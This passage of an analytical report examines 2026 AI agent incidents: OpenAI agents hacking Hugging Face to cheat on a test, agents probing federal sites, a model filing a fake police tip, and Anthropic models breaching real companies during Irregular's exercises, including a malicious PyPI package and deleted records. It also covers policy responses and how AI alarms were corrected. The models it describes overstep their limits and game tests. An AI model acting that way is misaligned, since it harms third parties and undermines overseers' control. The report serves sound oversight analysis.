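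John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, went further and told the Hindustan Times that the July announcement was primarily a public-relations story, like OpenAI's warnings about an early model in 2019. Platformer called the marketing theory ridiculous, since OpenAI had let its models hack a partner and had not noticed for days. The later disclosures make the theory even less plausible, because a company seeking good publicity would be unlikely to reveal that its staff had looked into the problem in June and let the test continue.

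The opposing view is that the models were misaligned, meaning they pursued ends their makers did not intend. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that this is true even though the containment was sloppy. Nobody had told the agents not to attack another company to get the answers, but misalignment usually means following an instruction in a way nobody wanted.

The first reading would exclude the second only if human error could explain the whole event. Weak containment explains how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face, but not why most of them attacked it. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 percent joined in, while the rest had much the same access and did not. The attack required both the hole in OpenAI's test environment and the agents' behaviour. Hugging Face would have been unharmed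 if all the agents had stopped at the limits of their task, or if the environment had been secure.

Human error could still have explained the behaviour if OpenAI had told the agents to attack any system they liked, or if the agents could not have told their target from someone else's servers. The agents' reasoning, which METR and OpenAI quote, counts against both possibilities. This evidence is imperfect because the text a model produces while working may not fully reflect what determines its actions, but there is a lot of it and it is consistent.

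The system's goal was narrow, however. Marcus stressed in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that it had set itself no high-level goal and was just trying to cheat on a test. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's computers. So the incident is good evidence that models will go to great lengths to cheat on a test, and much weaker evidence that they have any other goal.

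OpenAI's findings about training also make the readings easier to reconcile. During a training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to find hidden files and probe the system became more common, and training then reinforced them. Khlaaf could fairly call this another engineering failure, since people at OpenAI had designed that training, and a researcher who worries about misalignment would describe it in almost the same words. People can still disagree about whether the models have "intent" while agreeing that OpenAI did not intend what the models did.

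As Entman would expect, the remedies people propose depend on which reading they accept, but the human-error reading is no more comfortable for OpenAI. If supervision failed, legislators can demand monitoring, audits and prompt reports, and courts can ask who was negligent. Better supervision is still necessary if the models' behaviour was also at fault, but the way companies train models has to change too.

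### Federal websites and a false murder tip

In early autumn OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, some agents found developer keys for an Education Department service but gathered only public information. Others took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. The SEC said the agents had accessed no non-public information, and the Education Department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

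Anthropic published its own list on 9 October. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model was practising on randomly chosen websites when it came to a page for public tips about unsolved murders. It submitted an invented tip, posing as someone who might know about the case. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* describes a similar case, in which a test model filed 20 visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them.

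These events were real but did little harm, and Anthropic described their effect as minimal. The Philadelphia police accepted that their systems had not been harmed but called the delay in telling them "unacceptable". The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. A rule requiring prompt notification would have shortened only the nine-day delay. The lack of harm was also due to the police's own spam filter, not to anything Anthropic had done.

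### Testing the responses

The table lists the main responses and what is known about their origins. "Not known" means that the question cannot be answered from the public record.

| Response | Date | Planned before July 2026? | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Signed in 2025 | Yes | Frontier AI risks in general |
| Open letter from AI company employees | 28 July 2026 | Not known | The need to pace automated AI development |
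| Framework for government review of new models | 4 August | Yes, under a June order | Innovation and security |
| House Democrats' questions to OpenAI | 10 August | No | The incident |
| OpenAI's first training pause | Announced 18 August | No sign of it | The incident and more capable models |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | 3 September | Not known | The incident |
| Senator Hawley's investigation | 10 September | No | OpenAI's decision to continue testing |
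| White House accord | 29 September | The voluntary approach, yes | Safety and public trust |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Disclosed 30 September | No sign of it | A series of agent incidents |
| White House notification requirement | October | No sign of it | National security and Anthropic's incidents |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | 16 November | No | The incident |

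The August framework is the clearest example of a policy that looks like a response to the incident but originated before it. On 4 August officials met the leading AI companies at the White House to discuss how the government would review new models before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) presented the meeting as following the recent incidents, and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to the arrangement. President Trump had already ordered a voluntary review scheme in June, however. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes that order partly to an earlier debate about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* shows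 that all the major American laboratories had agreed to such testing before the order. The incident therefore fails the hoop test as the origin of the framework. It may have made the companies more willing to agree, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short accord stating that developers should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all three. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* highlights a clause asking companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways, and connects it with the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The summer's incidents probably prompted that clause, but the accord's other proposals are older. OpenAI had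 called for compulsory independent audits in a June policy paper.

The accord may add little oversight, and it barely qualifies as oversight if the term means outside control. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it sets no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors. Trump called it morally binding. According to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026), he told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other". AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, argues that the signatories already had all four layers and would benefit if Congress later made them compulsory for smaller rivals. The accord does say that it may make sense to turn the steps into law.

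OpenAI's training pauses don't qualify either, because OpenAI imposed them on itself and could end them at any time. Its reasons for the first pause were mixed. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that OpenAI spoke of the risks of more capable models when it announced the pause on 18 August. A week later, OpenAI gave the incident and the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model as separate reasons for its new safeguards. The Associated Press dates the pause to July, perhaps because OpenAI began delaying training runs before announcing it. The second pause is easier to explain because it came only hours after the disclosure about federal websites.

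The employees' letter of 28 July shows why dates alone are weak evidence of what prompted a response. It appeared a week after OpenAI's admission, with 1,386 signatures from people at the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that regards loss of control of AI as the world's most pressing problem, lists it among the responses to the incident. But the signatories asked the government to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which concerns AI systems that do AI research, not escapes from test environments. Organisers may well have started collecting signatures before OpenAI's admission on 21 July. On 12 September, Amodei again argued for slowing down, in an essay called "Pacing the Frontier", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. By then they could also cite the August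 reports and were under pressure from their own staff.

Investigations are much easier to connect with the incident because they were about it. Representative Greg Casar and 29 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions on 10 August, and Casar called its answers "insufficient" on 2 September. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 10 September and said it was "reckless" of OpenAI to keep testing in an environment it knew the agents had compromised. The FTC is investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies contain their agents and disclose incidents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

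Hawley and California both relied on the idea that people had failed. OpenAI had included evidence for this in its August report, such as the May warning and the decision of 27 June. Its candour may therefore have hurt the company, and METR worried that this kind of harm would discourage disclosure.

The later, almost harmless incidents probably did more than the Hugging Face incident to bring about the White House notification requirement. According to the AFP report in the Khaleej Times, which cites Axios, Anthropic's incidents prompted the White House to require AI companies to report security incidents and correct them. Officials told Axios that this was "not optional". They had resisted binding rules all summer, and Trump had said after the federal-website disclosures that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". They may have changed course partly because Anthropic's list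 of affected organisations included the White House. The requirement is less firm than it sounds, because UA.News found no mention of how the government would check compliance or punish companies that ignored it.

### Bills and the older state laws

Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announced a bill on 3 September to ban superintelligent AI and halt advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. They cited the incident, but it was by then the most famous AI story of the year, so the citation is weaker evidence that it influenced the bill. The proposal also goes well beyond what the incident alone could justify. By early December, the newsletter *Transformer* counted three other major proposals in Congress for regulating advanced AI. One would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which is what happened to Hugging Face. The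 similarity suggests that the incident influenced the proposal but does not prove it. None of the bills had become law.

The governors of California and New York both signed AI safety laws in 2025, before any agent had broken into Hugging Face, which counts against the idea that it takes an incident to prompt new rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report. New York opened registration for developers in November 2026, and someone who knew only the order of events might have counted this as another response to that summer's incident.

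The comparison is also evidence against simple versions of the theory of focusing events. Two states passed binding rules without an incident of this kind, while Congress passed nothing in the four months after this one. Congress might have produced fewer bills and inquiries without the incident, but political conditions, especially a president who opposes new rules, evidently mattered more to the outcome than the size of the story.

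### Whether officials were following the news

Some of these steps could have happened without press coverage. Anthropic told the State Department and the White House about its incidents directly, and those conversations are enough to explain the notification requirement. Anthropic also told the Philadelphia police about the false tip before the public learned of it.

Pressure from the press for fuller disclosure had less effect on OpenAI than the order of headlines suggests. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report the same day. But OpenAI had already said in its original post on 21 July that it would share its findings once the investigation was complete. The pressure may have made that promise more specific. It may also have helped bring in METR and Redwood Research, whose involvement OpenAI announced on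 29 July, although OpenAI had been working with other outside advisers since the first days. Platformer notes that the law did not require OpenAI to publish as much as it did, and that the story "roared back to life" when the outside investigators reported.

The best evidence that coverage mattered is that companies feared it. By 24 July, three days after OpenAI's admission, firms including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta had signed an open letter urging the government not to ban AI models that anyone can download. They were defending themselves against a ban that might follow from OpenAI's accident. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, explains that many people expected downloadable models to gain similar abilities within months. OpenAI's models were not downloadable, and Hugging Face had used a downloadable Chinese model to analyse the attack after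 the safety filters on American ones refused the task. Sherman (2026) made that point in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 23 July.

There is less evidence for members of Congress. Casar and Hawley could have learned everything they cited from OpenAI's own posts, METR or newspapers, and their published letters would look much the same whichever source they used. Their offices' emails and early drafts could show which source came first, but nobody outside those offices has them. The closest available comparison is the five days after 16 July, when the intrusion was already public and the police knew about it, but none of the congressional actions in the table had begun.

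## Four AI alarms that were corrected

Later disclosures mostly made the Hugging Face incident look worse, but in four other cases between 2017 and 2026, someone publicly corrected an alarming story about AI. Facebook had not panicked over chatbots that invented a language, a US Air Force drone had not killed its operator in a simulation, and Anthropic's Mythos model had not hacked the National Security Agency (NSA) from outside. In the fourth case, AI models did break into other companies' systems, but through an internet connection that people had left open.

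### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

In June 2017, researchers at Facebook published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper on training chatbots to bargain. Two programs had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each had its own list of what the items were worth and could not see the other's. The researchers first trained the programs to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then let them practise and scored them on the deals they reached, not on whether their messages were proper English. When both programs kept learning, the messages drifted into strings of repeated words. Facebook wanted bots that could bargain with people, so the researchers kept one program fixed and let only the other learn.

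On 14 July, *Fast Company* published a sample of the garbled messages under a headline about whether people should stop AI from inventing languages. Over the next two weeks, other outlets, including the *Independent* and British tabloids, turned this into a story about Facebook shutting the bots down because they had started talking in their own language. Some reported that the engineers had panicked. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were arguing in public that month about whether AI was dangerous, which probably helped the story spread.

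Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, replied on 31 July, 17 days after Fast Company's article. He called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and explained that researchers change the settings of experiments all the time, and nobody calls that shutting down an AI. Gizmodo published a debunking the same day, and the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes followed within about a day.

The coverage misdescribed a real event. The programs' messages did drift away from English, and the researchers did change the experiment, but for a mundane reason. Batra had made no claim that he needed to withdraw, and he denied only the shutdown and the motive. No government appears to have acted on the story. Readers could check his account more easily than usual because the paper had explained the drift a month before the alarm and Facebook had released the code.

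### The drone and its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. The society's blog quoted him describing a drone that the Air Force was training "in simulation" to destroy missile sites. In his account, the drone earned points for each site it destroyed, and it killed its human operator because the operator sometimes forbade a strike. Saving Journalism's *The problem with "official sources say"* reproduces Vice's first report, which presented this as a test that had taken place.

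The story spread around the world on 1 June. An Air Force spokeswoman told Insider that the service had run no such simulation, and on 2 June the society added a statement from Hamilton, who said he "mis-spoke". According to the update quoted in Saving Journalism, he had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The correction came about ten days after his talk but only about a day after the story spread.

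This was a false alarm in the strict sense, because there had been no simulation. Hamilton withdrew his claim that one had taken place but maintained that the outcome was plausible, and a system that earns points for destroying targets can earn more by removing whoever stops it. Officials do not seem to have acted on the story. The Pentagon had revised its directive on autonomous weapons that January, four months before he spoke.

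Saving Journalism doesn't blame the reporters for Hamilton's mistake, since they quoted him correctly, but it fairly criticises them for publishing without asking how the simulation worked. It goes too far in claiming that the story would have been almost meaningless even if true. A real simulation with that result would have exposed a badly designed score before anyone put it in a real drone, which is one purpose of simulations. Vice also listed other examples of AI "going rogue", including one about a lawyer who had filed court papers containing cases invented by ChatGPT, and correcting the drone story didn't make that list any less misleading.

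### Mythos and the NSA

The claim about Mythos began on 11 June 2026 at a hearing where Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was arguing for compulsory tests of advanced AI models before release. Warner said General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos needed only hours, rather than weeks, to get into "almost all of our classified systems". *The Economist* quoted the remark on 14 June in an article that at first attracted little notice, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems*.

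The following weekend, people on social media cited the quotation to claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that the NSA had reportedly used Mythos itself in a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. On 21 June, Shashank Joshi, the *Economist* editor who had written the article, said on X that the quotation should not be read literally and that he should have added caveats. He clarified this a week after the article and within a day or two of the posts that made it widely known.

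IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* makes the correction sound broader than it was. Joshi stood by the quotation, and his statement did not establish what had happened in the test. He had not seen the test, but he reasonably inferred that the result "surely depends" on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. Tom's Hardware then reported as fact that Mythos had been paired with other tools under highly specific simulated conditions. Readers would have learned more about how the test worked from Joshi's hedged wording.

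This event was also misdescribed, but much of the original worry remains. Although an authorised test is far less alarming than an intrusion, an attacker with a similar model might get into the same systems if Rudd's description was even roughly right. The NSA has not published its findings, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether "almost all" meant every important network or a few old ones.

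### The export order

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version with more safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not sort users by nationality, so it shut off general access, although IBTimes UK reports that some American partners kept theirs. According to Straight Arrow, the United States had never before applied export controls directly to an AI model.

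The government issued the order two days before the *Economist* article and more than a week before the posts spread, so neither could have prompted it. Some coverage could suggest that the viral claim did. Tom's Hardware wrote that the quotation appeared to supply the "missing context" for the order, and even Straight Arrow's debunking introduces the loss of access for America's allies as one of the "real costs" of the confusion.

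The dates do not rule out Warner's remark, made the day before, or the NSA's test. Tom's Hardware dates the test to 11 June, but the other two outlets give that as the date of Warner's remark. Rudd had already briefed Warner by then, so the test was probably earlier. Officials could have heard about it directly from the NSA rather than from the press.

The available evidence points to a trigger other than the NSA test. IBTimes UK cites a Fortune report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent after Amazon researchers got a Mythos-class model to describe restricted methods of attack. Anthropic said the government gave no specific reason in its letter, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. These accounts fit each other, but they fit the NSA test less well,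 because the NSA was an approved user running an authorised attack and would have had little need to trick the model. Officials who knew about the test may still have taken Amazon's warning more seriously because of it.

The shutdown was still in force when Joshi posted his clarification. By then, Anthropic and the White House were working on a way to score the severity of jailbreaks, and President Trump had said he no longer considered Anthropic's chief executive a national security threat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had lost access to Mythos, seems to have regained it by late July. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI began evaluating models from OpenAI and another laboratory on 25 July, and Anthropic has confirmed that AISI's tests included Mythos 5. By November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking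 behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 was broadly available and organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2. The general shutdown had therefore ended, but this does not establish when the government lifted its order or whether it kept some conditions. Joshi's correction is unlikely to have influenced the end of the shutdown, since the order was never based on the claim he addressed.

### An open connection at Irregular

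After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described six test runs out of 141,006 in which the company's models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three organisations. All six runs used exercises from Irregular, an Israeli start-up with about 35 employees that tests models for several large laboratories.

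In these exercises, known as capture the flag, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic stated in its instructions that the model had no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. The model used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model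 scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it stopped.

Anthropic described these events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that people had set up the test badly and the models had mostly done what the exercise asked. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the misunderstanding about internet access on the first day, so anyone who read past the headline had the ordinary explanation.

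Other laboratories announced their cases over the next seven weeks. OpenAI disclosed its case on 4 August, and Meta's was public by 7 August. Google said nothing until the *Wall Street Journal* asked, then confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May by guessing passwords and using login details it found online. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google had at first chosen not to disclose this because there had been no damage. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that Irregular had told the laboratories in late July, so the gaps between the announcements made one contractor's problem look like a series of new breakouts.

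### How many cases there were

Later that summer, Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that all the disclosures concerned one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". The Dossier's *The New 'Rogue AI' Panic Doesn't Hold Up To Scrutiny*, a partisan commentary hostile to AI regulation, counted five incidents and blamed Irregular for all of them. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth Anthropic incident, from January, which the company's first search had missed.

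These totals differ mainly because people were counting different things at different times.

| What is being counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Underlying problems, according to Irregular | 1 |
| Laboratories affected, by 18 September | 4 |
| Anthropic's incidents, as reported in July | 3, in 6 runs |
| Anthropic's incidents, as reported in September | 4, in 7 runs |
| Incidents in The Dossier's count (Anthropic 3, OpenAI 1, Meta 1) | 5 |
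| All four laboratories' cases added together (Anthropic 4, OpenAI 1, Meta 1, Google 3) | 9 |

Nine is the best total for most purposes, but it is not the number of victims. Models from more than one laboratory attacked the company with the unlucky name, so adding up the announcements counts it more than once, but the PyPI package alone ran on 15 systems. The total also leaves out 19 events in AISI's own tests. OpenAI announced two of those in the same post as its Irregular case, but AISI had deliberately turned on internet access.

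Irregular's count of one is hard to defend. It wrote that the issue came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic had reported that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. The PyPI attack also had nothing to do with a company's name. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, the Surrey professor who had objected to calling OpenAI's agents rogue, saying that a shared root cause "is not the same thing as a single incident". The AI Incident Database's editors gave each of Anthropic's three July incidents its own entry, with *Incident 1628* covering only the PyPI attack, so anyone using the database to measure trends would count three incidents that Irregular treated as part of one.

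### Why "no sandbox escape" is true but incomplete

A sandbox is a closed environment where software can run without affecting anything outside it. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had used a previously unknown flaw to escape one. Irregular's exercises had an open path to the internet, so the models had no barrier to break. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action".

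That statement corrects headlines such as InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026). The error persisted in other coverage. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* covered Irregular's own explanation but still called the incidents sandbox escapes in its headline. In September, TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reported that the agents "broke containment".

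The correction covers how the models got out but little of what happened next. The companies they broke into had not agreed to take part in a test, and the two that Anthropic reached first had not noticed the intrusions. The damage was also greater than Anthropic first described. Its September report mentions that Opus 4.7 downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records, neither of which appeared in the July account.

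In September, Anthropic also withdrew its reassuring interpretation of the models' behaviour, having largely accepted in July what the models wrote in their reasoning. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Anthropic now reran the model from several points in the record, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

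The researchers found a similar problem with the July report's most reassuring finding, that the newest model had stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real. When they reran that case, the model usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

Later tests also suggest that the open connection was only part of the explanation. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested several models across more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. If a weak sandbox were enough to explain the models' behavior, the two rates should have been similar. Constantin therefore oversimplified in arguing, ten days after Anthropic's reassessment, that a misconfigured test reveals a problem with supplier management rather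 than with models.

Anthropic still thought, as it had in its first account, that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. It found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond the exercise, worked together or hidden what they did. Anyone who took "escaped" to mean that the software was rebelling had been misled.

The Irregular case was therefore partly a misdescribed event and partly a real event with an ordinary cause. The finding was not fully benign, because the later inquiry found more harm and worse behaviour than the first.

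It is also the only one of the four alarms that a lawmaker is known to have used to argue for a bill. According to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, which relays a CNBC report, Representative Ted Lieu cited the recent break-ins when he called for Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act that year. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to stop or restrict their models. The correction about the sandbox did not remove his argument, because the incidents did happen. But better monitoring would have helped more than a kill switch, which works only if someone knows to use it. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until July, at least six months after the first known break-in.

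### Who corrected the stories, and how fast

| Alarm | Who corrected it | How soon | What they withdrew or denied | Kind of finding | Official action resting on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook chatbots | A researcher on the project, then news and fact-checking sites | 17 days after Fast Company's article | The shutdown and the panic | Misdescribed | None apparent |
| Air Force drone | The Air Force and the officer himself | About a day after the story spread | The simulation, but not the warning | False alarm | None apparent |
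| Mythos and the NSA | The journalist who had published the quotation | A week after the article | The literal reading, but not the quotation | Misdescribed | None; the export order came first |
| Irregular: "escape" | Anthropic, then Irregular | In Anthropic's first announcement; Irregular within eight days | The idea that models had broken out of a closed environment | Misdescribed, with an ordinary cause | Lieu cited the incidents for a bill that had not become law |
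| Irregular: "operational failure" | Anthropic | 41 days after its first report | Its own reassuring interpretation | Worse than first reported | None apparent |

The people closest to an event were the quickest to correct the story because they already had the facts. Hamilton knew there had been no simulation, and Batra knew why his team had changed the experiment. But they waited until the story was famous. Hamilton's words were on the society's website for days before he explained them, and Joshi added his caveats only after his article went viral. The delay before a correction is therefore much longer when measured from first publication than from the peak of attention.

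Hamilton, Joshi and, in September, Anthropic all admitted their own mistakes, which makes their statements more credible than an ordinary denial. But Hamilton may have been under pressure from the Air Force, whose denial served its own interests. Irregular had the most to lose in the fourth case, since its business depends on laboratories trusting its tests. Its correction about the sandbox was accurate, but in the same statement it reduced several break-ins to one issue and argued that they revealed nothing notable about any model. Anthropic's reassessment contradicts that last claim.

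Outsiders were slower and mostly depended on what the companies released. Gizmodo and Snopes could debunk the chatbot story quickly because the paper was already public. Experts interviewed by The Record could point out contradictions in Irregular's post, but they had no logs to show what had happened. Woodward complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular did not say how many incidents there were in total, and wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had not yet commented.

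Anthropic let outsiders check more of its account. It published the record of the PyPI attack and agreed to let METR, the independent evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face incident, examine its records and interview its employees for at least eight weeks. Meta promised a full account once it had established the facts, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*. Google did not name the companies Gemini had entered or the version of the model. It said Gemini had stopped in all three cases after reaching real companies, but outsiders could not rerun those tests. Anthropic had rerun its own tests before concluding that its model's restraint might have been luck.

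## Studies of whether corrections reach readers and change beliefs

People who read an alarming story may never see the correction, or may see it and barely change their minds. Sofia Rubinson, an editor at the media-rating company NewsGuard, told Straight Arrow that clarifications like the one about Mythos often don't reach the people who believed the original claim. Researchers have measured both problems, mostly in medicine and politics. Corrections usually persuade at least some of the people who read them, but many people never read them.

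### Newspaper coverage of refuted findings

Medical research is well suited to studying whether corrections reach readers, because scientists test the same claims repeatedly and leave a fairly clear record of which first reports were wrong. Gonon, Konsman and colleagues (2012), in *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False*, identified the ten studies of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that English-language newspapers covered most in the 1990s, and looked for related research up to 2011. Newspapers had published 223 articles on the ten studies and 57 on 67 related studies. Only one of those 57 articles reported that later work had weakened an earlier finding.

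Seven of the ten studies were the first on their question. Later research refuted or greatly weakened six of them, and the seventh looked doubtful. In 1999, for example, scientists scanned the brains of six adults with ADHD and reported 70 percent more of a protein called the dopamine transporter than in healthy people. Gonon and colleagues counted 37 newspaper articles about this, including one in the *Boston Globe* that presented brain scans as a possible test for the disorder. Eleven later studies and a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, did not support the finding, and newspapers published three articles about them in total.

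In *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017) examined 4,723 studies that linked risk factors or biological markers to diseases such as depression, Alzheimer's and breast cancer. Newspapers had covered 156 of these studies, 53 of which were the first on their question. Later meta-analyses did not confirm 35 of those 53. Newspapers had published 234 articles about these 35 findings, but only four articles reported that one of them had not held up. All four concerned a 2003 claim that a gene made people under stress more prone to depression. Newspapers had published 50 articles about the original study.

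Applying the 234-to-4 ratio to AI incidents would be a mistake. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues searched only for newspaper articles published within a month of each study, so they missed television and later features. They also counted a finding as unconfirmed if its effect was real but less than half as large as first reported. Most importantly, the refutations came out over years, often in less prestigious journals. An AI company that disputes a famous story within days, through its own press office, has a much better chance of coverage.

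Newspapers sometimes cover reassuring findings. One of the ten ADHD studies reported in 1994 that sugar and the sweetener aspartame had no effect on children's behaviour, even when their parents thought they were sensitive to sugar. Newspapers ran 24 articles about it and 16 about a later meta-analysis that agreed. Many parents already worried about sugar and could act on the news. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues found a similar pattern. Nine studies that found no link between a disease and something people could choose to do or avoid received 65 articles, while five that found no link with genes or other fixed factors received ten. A benign finding about an AI incident is therefore more likely to make news if the alarm is already famous. The story about Facebook's chatbots, for example, was already famous when the BBC and others debunked it.

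### Corrections on social media

On social media, a correction can appear beneath the claim. Users of X can propose explanatory "Community Notes" for misleading posts, and X displays those that other users rate as helpful. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health. The median time from a post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and users took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict on whether the note was helpful. Almost 88 percent of the notes never received enough ratings for a verdict, so ordinary readers never saw them. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the system, concludes that people engage less with a post once a note appears, but that such delays limit the overall benefit.

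Informal corrections in comments appear much faster than Community Notes. According to *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), 99.3 percent of posts that eventually carried a note had received a fact-checking comment within two hours. But a comment is easy to miss among hundreds of others, and readers who notice it may not be persuaded. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (2025), Altay, Andı and colleagues showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom real Facebook posts about COVID-19, some of them false. A short correcting comment reduced belief in the false posts by between 1 and 11 percent, and most of these reductions could have been due to chance. A link to a news organisation's fact-check made little difference. In the United Kingdom, few participants had believed the false posts to begin with, so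 comments could not reduce belief much.

People who repeat a discredited claim are often unaware that it has been corrected. *Retracted Articles about COVID-19 Vaccines Enable Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* (2023) found misinformation in 587 of 1,114 original posts about retracted scientific papers. More of the posts containing misinformation came from users who were unaware of the retraction than from users trying to make a political issue of it. Better publicity could have helped the unaware users. However, public corrections may not make the people corrected more careful afterwards. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports no detectable fall in users' misleading posts after their earlier posts were corrected.

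A correction can also reach many people without stopping the behaviour that the alarm caused. In March 2020, Japanese Twitter users spread a false rumour that COVID-19 was causing a shortage of toilet paper. The correction spread more widely than the rumour, according to *Do you trust experts on Twitter?* (2021), but people kept buying too much. Shoppers who know the rumour is false may still buy early because they expect others to panic. *Corrective Information Does Not Necessarily Curb Social Disruption* (2021) used data on these posts to model sales, and excess buying in the model was lowest when nobody shared the correction. This is poor evidence for staying silent, because the simulation assumed that the rumour would spread no further without corrections, an assumption the researchers considered unrealistic.

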